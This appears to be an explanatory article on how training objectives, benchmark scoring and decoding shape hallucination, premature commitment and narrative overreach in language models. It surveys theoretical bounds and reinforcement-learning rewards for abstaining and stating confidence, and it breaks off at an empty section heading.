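# Inductive biases against hallucination, premature commitment and narrative overreach in language models

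## What an inductive bias is, and the three errors in question

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system favour one answer over another when its data fit both. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get such biases from the text they learn from, the way their developers reward them, and the rule that turns their calculations into words. These biases help determine whether a model that lacks a fact produces "I don't know" or a made-up answer.

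Researchers have tried to change these biases to reduce three kinds of error. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Premature commitment means settling on an answer before using the evidence or reasoning that should decide it. Narrative overreach is a coherent account that claims more than its evidence supports, even if each sentence sounds reasonable.

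### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. From the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on model training, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

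Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the model over huge amounts of text and adjust it to predict each next token. The penalty at each step is the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the training text contains the sentence "The council closed the bridge because of corrosion," a model that gave "corrosion" a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

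The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so it would be the same if a flood really had closed the bridge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining text contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that next-word pretraining therefore creates statistical pressure towards hallucination.

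A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, continuing the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and 2009 beginning on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

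That further training usually starts with instruction tuning, where the model learns from example questions and answers, still one token at a time. Preference tuning instead trains on whole responses, which people compare, and shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reward it. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It then makes answers scoring above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where rᵢ is the score of answer i.

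The trained model gives each possible next token a probability, and a decoding rule uses these probabilities to produce text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to sum to one, and draws a token at random according to the new probabilities. If a model gives "corrosion" 0.5, "flooding" 0.3 and "ice" 0.2, setting T to 0.5 raises "corrosion" to about 0.66, and setting T to 2 lowers it to about 0.42. As T approaches zero, temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran a question-answering system ten times on each question and chose a temperature of 0.5 because runs at zero were identical and runs at 1.0 were much noisier.

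Decoding can also hide a model's uncertainty. With greedy decoding, this model prints "because of corrosion", and the sentence doesn't show that other continuations had half the probability.

### Bias in the strict sense and in a wider one

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition in 1980. A bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995, *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*).

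In their toy-block example, a learner sees a small blue cube stay put on a table and a small red sphere roll off. It could conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not, or that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both rules fit these observations, but they give different predictions for a small blue sphere. A learner built to look at shape will correctly predict that it rolls off, while one built to look at size and colour will get it wrong from the same data.

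*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) stresses that "bias" here has a limited sense, in which a system is biased simply because it picks among conclusions that the data leave open. This has nothing to do with prejudice, and the choice may be quite unbiased by other standards if it tracks a relevant difference between the conclusions.

Every learner needs some bias, but the wrong bias can make the right answer impossible to learn. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of a model that can only draw straight lines, y = Ax + B. If the true relationship is y = x², the model can't learn it, however much data it gets. Gordon and desJardins report the "no-free-lunch" results, which establish that no learner beats another when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems. A bias can therefore only suit some kinds of problem better than others. For example, a strong tendency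 to answer "I don't know" might help with questions about strangers' birthdays but hurt on simple arithmetic.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a learner needs a stronger bias when its sample is small and its problem complex. Language models train on enormous samples, but the sample that matters is the text relevant to the question at hand. For a birthday that appears once in the training text, or never, that sample is tiny or empty, and something other than the data has to determine what the model writes.

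Developers can build in a preference through their choice of data, including how often to repeat it and what to leave out. The *Primer* counts even adding rotated copies of a picture as an inductive bias, since it relies on knowing that rotation does not change what the picture shows. Developers can also build in a preference through the architecture (the structure of the network) and the objective, such as log loss. *The Technology of Outrage* places many biases there, some deliberate and some that nobody understands well.

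Rewards and decoding rules are biases only in a wider sense. A reward adds information about what developers want, so it changes the task as well as how the model chooses among answers. A decoding rule acts after learning has finished, so changing the temperature from 0.5 to 2 leaves the model's weights unchanged. Gordon and desJardins broadened Mitchell's definition to include any factor that influences how a learner defines or selects its hypotheses. That covers rewards but not decoding rules, which select words rather than hypotheses.

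The wider usage is convenient because a preference may look the same to a reader wherever it came from. A model might abstain often because its training text contained many admissions of ignorance, because training rewarded them, or because a rule blocks answers below some level of confidence. Anyone trying to fix the model needs to know which, because removing the rule restores the old behaviour at once, while undoing the effect of the reward takes more training.

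### One closed bridge, three errors

An invented example helps to distinguish the errors. Someone asks a model for a short report on why Mill Bridge closed, and supplies four documents. A river log shows that the water reached its highest level in ten years in late February. An inspector's note of 3 March reports a crack in a main girder. The council's order of 4 March closes the bridge because of the crack. A laboratory report from April is inconclusive about what caused the crack. A sound answer would be: "The council closed Mill Bridge on 4 March because of a crack in a main girder. The cause of the crack is unknown."

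To see a hallucination alone, suppose the model uses all four documents and writes those same two sentences, but adds that the bridge opened in 1962. The date is plausible and stated without hedging, but the documents give no opening date, and the bridge opened in 1974. The explanation of the closure is still sound, and the model skipped no evidence in reaching it.

The model might instead read the inspector's note first and settle on the crack as the reason, so that nothing it reads afterwards can change its answer. It then writes, "The council closed Mill Bridge because of a crack in a main girder." That sentence is true, the documents support it, and it claims no more than they do. The model has still committed prematurely, because it settled on a reason before reading the council's order, which should have decided the matter. If the order had cited a failed bearing, the model would have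 written the same sentence. Nobody could detect this error from the text alone.

Mehta and Datta use "premature commitment" a little more narrowly, only for early settling that prevents useful revision. The lucky bridge report would fall just short of that definition. They do not treat settling as an error in itself, and their measure of it did not distinguish correct answers from confidently wrong ones.

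Narrative overreach can also occur without a false sentence. This time the model reads all the documents and writes: "In late February the river rose to its highest level in ten years. Days later an inspector found a crack in a main girder, and the council closed the bridge." Each statement is true and matches the documents. Most readers will still conclude that the flood cracked the girder, which the laboratory could not establish. The order of the sentences and the omission of the laboratory result create that impression, and a fact-checker who checked the report line by line would pass it.

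The closest published idea is "epistemic overreach", which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*. They asked models to explain unusual days in records of students' sleep, activity and mood. They define overreach as implying more than the records can justify, even without an obviously false claim. For example, a model might correctly report that a student moved less on Tuesday but attribute this to stress, which no sensor had measured. They score explanations for unsupported causes, unacknowledged gaps in the data, overconfident language, mistakes about timing, and diagnosis.

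Narrative overreach and hallucination can overlap. If the report had stated that the flood cracked the girder, it would have both overreached and presented an unsupported statement as fact. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) offers a usable distinction in its instructions for grading claims in computer science papers. A claim is "contradicted" when the evidence goes against it and "overstated" when the results support only a weaker or narrower version. Unlike "The bridge opened in 1962," an overstated claim contains a smaller, defensible claim.

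The errors can reinforce one another. Mehta and Datta point out that when an agent (a model that looks things up and takes actions over many steps) makes a wrong early choice, that choice can steer every later search and lead to a coherent but incorrect result. A model that settled on the flood after reading the river log might invent an engineer's warning to support that conclusion, then build a satisfying story around both.

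### Truth, faithfulness and calibration

To call a statement wrong, we need something to check it against. Suppose the bridge documents included a leaflet that misprinted the opening year as 1947. If the model's report repeats 1947, it is faithful to its source but false. The model could instead give the�true year, 1974, from its training text, but then the report would be unfaithful to its source.

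Researchers have used "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers working on summaries applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. The word later came to mean factual error in general. In the paper's example, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries may call that reply a hallucination, though someone who studies factual questions may not.

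Hallucination can also be intrinsic, meaning that it contradicts a source, or extrinsic, meaning that it adds to one. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) illustrates the extrinsic kind with a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The model names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be accurate, but the reference text does not contain it.

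Liu and colleagues propose to settle such disputes by making the yardstick explicit. An evaluator specifies a reference world W (a document, a database, the real world), the part of it relevant to the input x, and a policy P for conflicts, such as "the document overrides general knowledge". Each claim c in the output then comes out true, false or unknown. An output y hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false:

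there is a claim c in C(y) with T(x, c) = false

where C(y) is the set of claims in the output and T is the truth value under W and P. This definition is narrower than the one Alansari and Luqman use, which includes unsupported content. If no record of the bridge's opening survived anywhere, "1962" would be unknown for Liu and colleagues, and so no hallucination, while Alansari and Luqman would count it. A headline figure such as "40% fewer hallucinations" therefore means little until one knows which yardstick produced it.

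Liu and colleagues also insist on keeping "X is true" apart from "X is likely true". Only a definite figure, such as "70% likely", makes the hedged version something one can check, and checking it takes many answers. A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every level p

If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it marks as 70% certain should be correct. The confidence may be a number the model writes or one that researchers compute from its probabilities. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate or very useful, for example if it is right three times in ten and always reports 30% confidence. Calibration can also be easier to achieve than accuracy. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can decline a question in that language, whereas a model that knows some Māori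 has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Log loss encourages a kind of calibration, but to text rather than to the events the text describes. If a word follows a certain phrase 70% of the time, a model minimises its average loss by giving that word a probability of 0.7. If 70% of the articles about Mill Bridge blame the flood, the model's probability for "flood" as the cause will move towards 0.7, regardless of what happened to the girder.

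Wording also expresses confidence, even without numbers. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) contrasts the sentence "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory" with a version that opens "Without question" and claims that sleeplessness destroys the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned. The paper calls the mismatch between rhetoric and evidence "epistemic-rhetorical miscalibration".

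### Names for the same things

"Narrative overreach", "compression preference" and "late consolidation" are working labels. In papers, the more common terms for overreach are "overclaiming" and the longer ones above. Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". In psychology, "confabulation" means filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive, so it also fits some cases of overreach.

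A compression preference is a tendency to favour text that a short description can predict. The closest concept in the literature is simplicity bias, the preference for simple hypotheses. Gordon and desJardins trace its formal justification to Occam's razor and the minimum description length principle, but add that neither provides a method for finding simple hypotheses.

Late consolidation means keeping several answers possible and settling on one only near the end of generation. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models*, use "deferred commitment" for a closely related idea. Their models start from blank positions and fill them in over several rounds. The method fills the positions where the model is confident and leaves the uncertain ones blank until more of the surrounding text is in place. This delays the choice of individual tokens,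 but a model can leave a token blank for several rounds without keeping a second answer possible.

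## Why next-word prediction and accuracy scores favour guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to the log loss used in pretraining and to the right-or-wrong scores developers later use to compare models. Their article appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, after a 2025 preprint. For the preprint, the OpenAI team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

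Errors in the training text cause some hallucinations, but the theorems exclude these by assuming that every training text is true. A model could then avoid errors entirely by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting its training documents. Both strategies predict new text badly, though, so they do poorly on log loss. The remaining question is why a good predictor, trained on a limited sample of true text, should still write falsehoods.

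### From writing text to judging it

The proof recasts writing as a judging task. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. A fair coin toss decides which set the test-taker sees a text from. On heads, the text comes from V, drawn with the probability it has in the source of the training data. On tails, it comes from E, with every error equally likely. The test-taker must decide whether the text is valid.

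Any language model can take this test, because it gives each text x a probability, p̂(x). The rule is to call x valid if

p̂(x) > 1/|E|

and to call it an error otherwise, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove (their Theorem 1) that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv is the share of "is it valid?" questions it gets wrong. If a model's probabilities can't separate true texts from false ones, the model will write false ones at a rate of roughly twice err_iiv.

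The factor of two comes from the coin toss, which makes half the test items errors. There are |E| possible errors, so misjudging one by rating it above the cut-off adds 1/(2|E|) to the failure rate. The model writes that same error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.

The model can also fail by rating valid texts below the cut-off. Suppose it does this for 30% of real text, and so gets 15% of the test wrong. If its output resembles real text in this respect, about 30% of what it writes will also fall below the cut-off. Valid texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of its output below the cut-off, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E| there. The rest must be errors, so the bound subtracts |V|/|E|, which is small whenever a question has many more wrong answers than right ones.

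The bound can be very tight. Suppose the training data never mention a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so every date is classified as an error. This is correct for the 364 false dates but not for the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.73%.

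### What calibration does in the proof

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration to text rather than to facts. It is the gap between the share of real text that lies above the cut-off and the share of the model's output that does.

Pretraining keeps δ small because a large network can easily correct a large δ. Suppose every probability above the cut-off is multiplied by a factor s, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. δ equals the steepness of the loss at s = 1. If δ were large, a slightly different s would lower the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. A small δ is also a weak condition, because a model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero even though it has learned nothing about the language.

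The bound does not force errors on a model that always abstains, because δ is large for that model. Suppose nine in ten texts about a person's birthday give the date, and one in ten says it is unknown. The abstaining model puts all its output above the cut-off, where only a tenth of real text lies, so δ is 0.9. This cancels the rest of the bound, which is correct because the model never errs. But the model predicts the nine in ten texts that give a date very badly.

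### Facts that appear only once

To get from one birthday to an overall error rate, we need to estimate how much of what the model will be asked about was missing from its training data. Alan Turing's method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the share of examples that appear exactly once as the estimate. Suppose a data set mentions ten birthdays: Ana's four times, Ben's three times, and Carl's, Dina's and Eve's once each. If we remove one mention at random, the chance that the remaining nine don't include that person is three in ten, so about 30% of future mentions should concern someone new.

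Kalai and colleagues combine this estimate with the judging test. For a person missing from the data, the model's output can't depend on the true date, so the proof can treat that date as if someone drew it at random after training ended. On average the model then gets half of these judgements wrong, and the factor of two turns half into all. The resulting bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

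err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples that are once-seen facts, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The short version is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The corrections matter more than that suggests. With 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, a million examples guarantee only about 8%, while a hundred million guarantee 18%. With ten thousand examples the bound falls below zero and rules out nothing.

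The bound also can't be much higher, because a calibrated learner that memorises every date it sees, abstains as often as real text does, and otherwise guesses at random has an error rate close to sr.

The result builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not cover prompts or abstentions. Its example was a post about who ate what for lunch, and where. If half of such facts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the ones it writes. The theorem assumes, among other things, that no unseen fact is much more probable than the others. *Innovation* (2026) examines the case without this kind of assumption, where the error term is multiplied by the number of training documents and a large enough corpus makes the bound vacuous. The *Nature* version instead assumes that each answer is random and independent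 of the others. That is close to true of birthdays, but less so of someone's job or home town, where a name or a relative can provide a clue.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how hallucination changes with the share of training records that appear only once. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of once-seen records rose from 0 to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it, which is consistent with hallucination rising half as fast as the share of once-seen records instead of equally fast.

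Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose, including language models fine-tuned on short biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. This supports the theory's claim that there is a trade-off between calibration and avoiding hallucination. But they did not find stable coefficients across models and data, so nobody can use the formula to predict a commercial chatbot's error rate. The journal lists their reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", who appear to be Kalai and Vempala.

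### Why "I don't know" never wins

Later training could remove these errors, and it does remove many. Kalai and colleagues explain why some survive by looking at how benchmarks score answers. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Abstaining never maximises such a score, because some answer must have a chance above zero of being right, and giving that answer has a positive expected score. On 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays, random guessing scores about three points and produces about 997 false statements, while abstaining every time scores zero.

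"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy despite making nearly four times as many errors.

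### The correctness threshold

The usual remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

p − L(1 − p)

from giving it. This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L) = t

where t is the correctness threshold. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The OpenAI preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) At L = 3, a model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain. At 80% it expects 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = +0.2, and should answer.

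The scorer can get the same behaviour by giving t points for abstaining and none for an error. With t at 0.75, the model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining. This version may be easier to explain in a prompt, since the reward for abstaining equals the confidence needed to answer.

Several national exams penalise wrong answers or have done so in the past. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should include the scoring rule, which they call an "open rubric". Appropriate penalties vary, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how much weight a lift can carry. If the question omits the penalty, a model may lose points only because its developers assumed a different one. When the prompt includes the rule, the same model can guess if errors carry no penalty and abstain if the penalty is high.

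### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each table cell shows the average score without this check and then with it.

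| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

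The first column shows ordinary accuracy, and by that measure the check looks harmful for every model. Subtracting one column from the other gives the share of wrong answers, which accuracy leaves out. For GPT-5, that share fell from about 44% to about 14% with the check. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a loss of seven points and might drop the check.

With the rule stated, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is weaker support than it seems, because the prompt there told the models never to abstain, so the check picked the better of two answers instead of withholding doubtful ones. The second column shows that a penalty alone is enough for the check to improve the score, even when the model doesn't know about the penalty. Stating the rule also changed the models' own behaviour. Without any check, GPT-5's score at penalty 1 rose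 from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

That change was too small when the penalty for errors was larger. Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better never answering. A negative score at penalty 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although it had been instructed to answer only when more than 75% confident.

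Stating the rule also reversed the ranking of the two smaller models. When told that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's error rate also rose to 76.7%, so its earlier abstentions had prevented some correct answers as well as wrong ones.

The experiment used default settings and one kind of question. Three of the four authors have worked for OpenAI, which made one of the four models in the table. None of this affects the arithmetic of the scores, but the experiment leaves open whether the pattern holds for long answers, which may contain dozens of claims.

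### Models after later training

Theorem 1 applies to any language model, including a finished chatbot. But only pretraining gives a reason to expect a small δ, and later training optimises other things. Kalai and Vempala cite GPT-4, whose probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They note that this measure of calibration differs from δ, but the change is consistent with δ rising after pretraining. When δ is large, the theorem is compatible with any error rate, including zero.

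The 2023 paper warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, despite its fatalistic title. The OpenAI preprint gives the counterexample of a system that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is badly miscalibrated as a predictor of text. It could still report its confidence accurately, so a system can give up calibration to text and keep the kind of calibration users care about.

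Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, arguing that every computable model must hallucinate. In their main proof, they list all models and all inputs, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's on the second, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one input. They also use the fact that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem).

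Neither argument shows that a model must state falsehoods. In the halting proof, the model must output 0 or 1 and cannot decline. The list argument defines the truth so that the models get it wrong, and any other output counts as a hallucination. Mohsin and colleagues treat refusal as a failure too, because it "reveals incompleteness". OpenAI agrees that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer, but argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. The two sides mostly disagree about whether declining counts as a failure, which it doesn't if the goal is fewer false statements.

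### Errors of reasoning

The once-seen bound applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, so it doesn't cover arithmetic or logic. A model can learn a rule for comparing numbers and use it to tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without having seen that pair. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for it to hallucinate in such cases.

Theorem 1 is broader, because a model can fail the judging test for other reasons, such as representing the problem badly. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1. The theorem correctly links the bad count to bad judgement, but we can't use it to predict which reasoning problems a model will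 fail.

The bound doesn't explain why models invent references, even though these are factual errors. Most books and articles appear many times online, on publishers' pages, CVs and reference lists, so few of them should be once-seen. Yet models have invented references often enough that lawyers have been fined as a result. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, and looking references up in a database as a remedy. But when a search finds nothing, a benchmark that marks answers only right or wrong still rewards inventing an answer over admitting that none was found.

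### Whether new scoring rules would change the models people use

The case for reform depends on leaderboards adopting penalties, developers choosing and training models to score well under them, and those models then abstaining appropriately for ordinary users. The SimpleQA results support one of these steps by showing that a different score would favour a different system. Kalai and colleagues did not retrain any model under the new rules.

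GPT-5-mini is evidence against a strong version of the incentive argument, in which accuracy scores prevent companies from making cautious models. OpenAI released it even though it declined most SimpleQA questions and scored below o4-mini on accuracy. Accuracy scores may still make cautious models less attractive.

Many models guess even when the prompt allows them to abstain. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. About a third of the 11,399 responses still classified a species that doesn't exist. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The best results show that models can learn to decline, but the prompt stated no penalty for wrong answers, so this was not a test of open rubrics.

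Ordinary users also rarely state a threshold. A model could learn to follow a stated rule that deducts 3 points for each error, yet go on guessing whenever a prompt doesn't mention points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that unstated rules are closer to real use, and that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained is a simplification, with no category for "probably" or for a partly right answer. This sorting also misses narrative overreach. The Mill Bridge report implied that a flood had cracked the girder, but it contained only true sentences, so a penalty for false ones would not lower its score.

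## Training rewards for abstaining and for stating confidence

Kalai and colleagues penalised errors only when scoring finished models. Other researchers have put the penalty into reinforcement learning, so that it changes the model. One design lets the model decline to answer during training, and rewards declining more than a wrong answer but less than a right one. The other makes the model answer every question and state its confidence, and rewards it for stating that confidence accurately. A user or program can then discard any answer whose confidence is too low for the task.

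Instructions alone often fail to make models abstain when they should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA adjusted more to their instructions, but still too little.

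### Abstaining as a scored action

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. It trains the model with GRPO, which compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same question. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one false answer. If both scored −1, they would tie and the model would learn nothing from them. Because the abstention scores 0, it beats the average and becomes more likely. If the group contains an abstention and a correct answer, the abstention falls below the average and becomes less likely. The model should therefore learn to abstain on questions where its attempts mostly fail.

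They trained two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. Their headline result, a fall in errors from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from Llama on one set, CRAG, with retrieved documents. In that test, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, while coverage fell from 92% to 76%.

Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B at each penalty on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got less than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. They then trained a larger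 model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Reward in training | Model and questions | Wrong | Coverage | Correct | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | Llama3.1-8B, four factual sets with documents | 54.1% | 91.8% | 37.7% | 41% |
| +1 correct, −1 otherwise | Llama3.1-8B, four factual sets with documents | 47.7% | 99.9% | 52.2% | 52% |
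| +1, 0, −1 (TruthRL) | Llama3.1-8B, four factual sets with documents | 18.8% | 63.2% | 44.4% | 70% |
| Penalty 0 | Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | 11.4% | about 100% | 88.6% | 89% |
| Penalty 1 | Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | 6.25% | 94% | 87.6% | 93% |
| Penalty 10 | Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | 2.75% | 66% | 63% | 96% |

On MATH, a penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered accuracy by one point. Raising the penalty to 10 lowered the error rate by another 3.5 points but reduced the share of correct answers by about 25 points. Compared with the two-valued reward, TruthRL lowered Llama's accuracy by about 8 points and its error rate by 29 points.

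The learned threshold was not always right. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps, Qwen without documents answered 3.6% of questions correctly and 5.3% incorrectly, so it would have scored better by never answering. The general result did hold when other researchers tested it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama3-8B with TruthRL's reward in *CalibraRL* and measured an error rate of 20% over three question sets, against 46% with a reward that counted only correct answers.

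Retrying can also turn some abstentions into correct answers. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave the penalty-1 model the same puzzle again each time it abstained, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Many of those abstentions must have come from one failed line of reasoning, since the same model could solve the puzzle on another try.

### One model for many thresholds

A fixed training penalty for errors suits only one level of risk. The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 0 averaged 0.84 points when errors were not penalized, but −2.36 when 20 points were deducted for each error. The model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 with the 20-point deduction.

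*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to follow a confidence target p written in the prompt. The model must answer if it is at least p confident and otherwise write "I am not sure", but it does not state how confident it is. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −p/(1 − p), so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above p.

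An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used the same rewards, but its model abstained about equally often at every target. He and colleagues trace this to the step in GRPO that divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If half the responses in a group are abstentions and half are errors, then after the division the abstentions always score +1 and the errors −1, whether the penalty for an error was 1 point or 9. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the size of the penalty rarely affected training.

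RLEC subtracts the group's average but does not divide. Without the division, questions with high targets can dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all three scores by (1 − p)ᵇ. Scaling them by the same factor leaves the best decision unchanged. The exponent b rises from 0 to 1 during training, which keeps the differences between targets large at first and makes the updates steadier later.

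He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 questions. Half were mathematics questions and half came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from multiple documents. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

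The prompt now controls how cautious the model is, but 81% is still well below the requested 90%. Results were much worse on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the larger model missed its targets by an average of 37 percentage points. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

### Reporting a confidence with every answer

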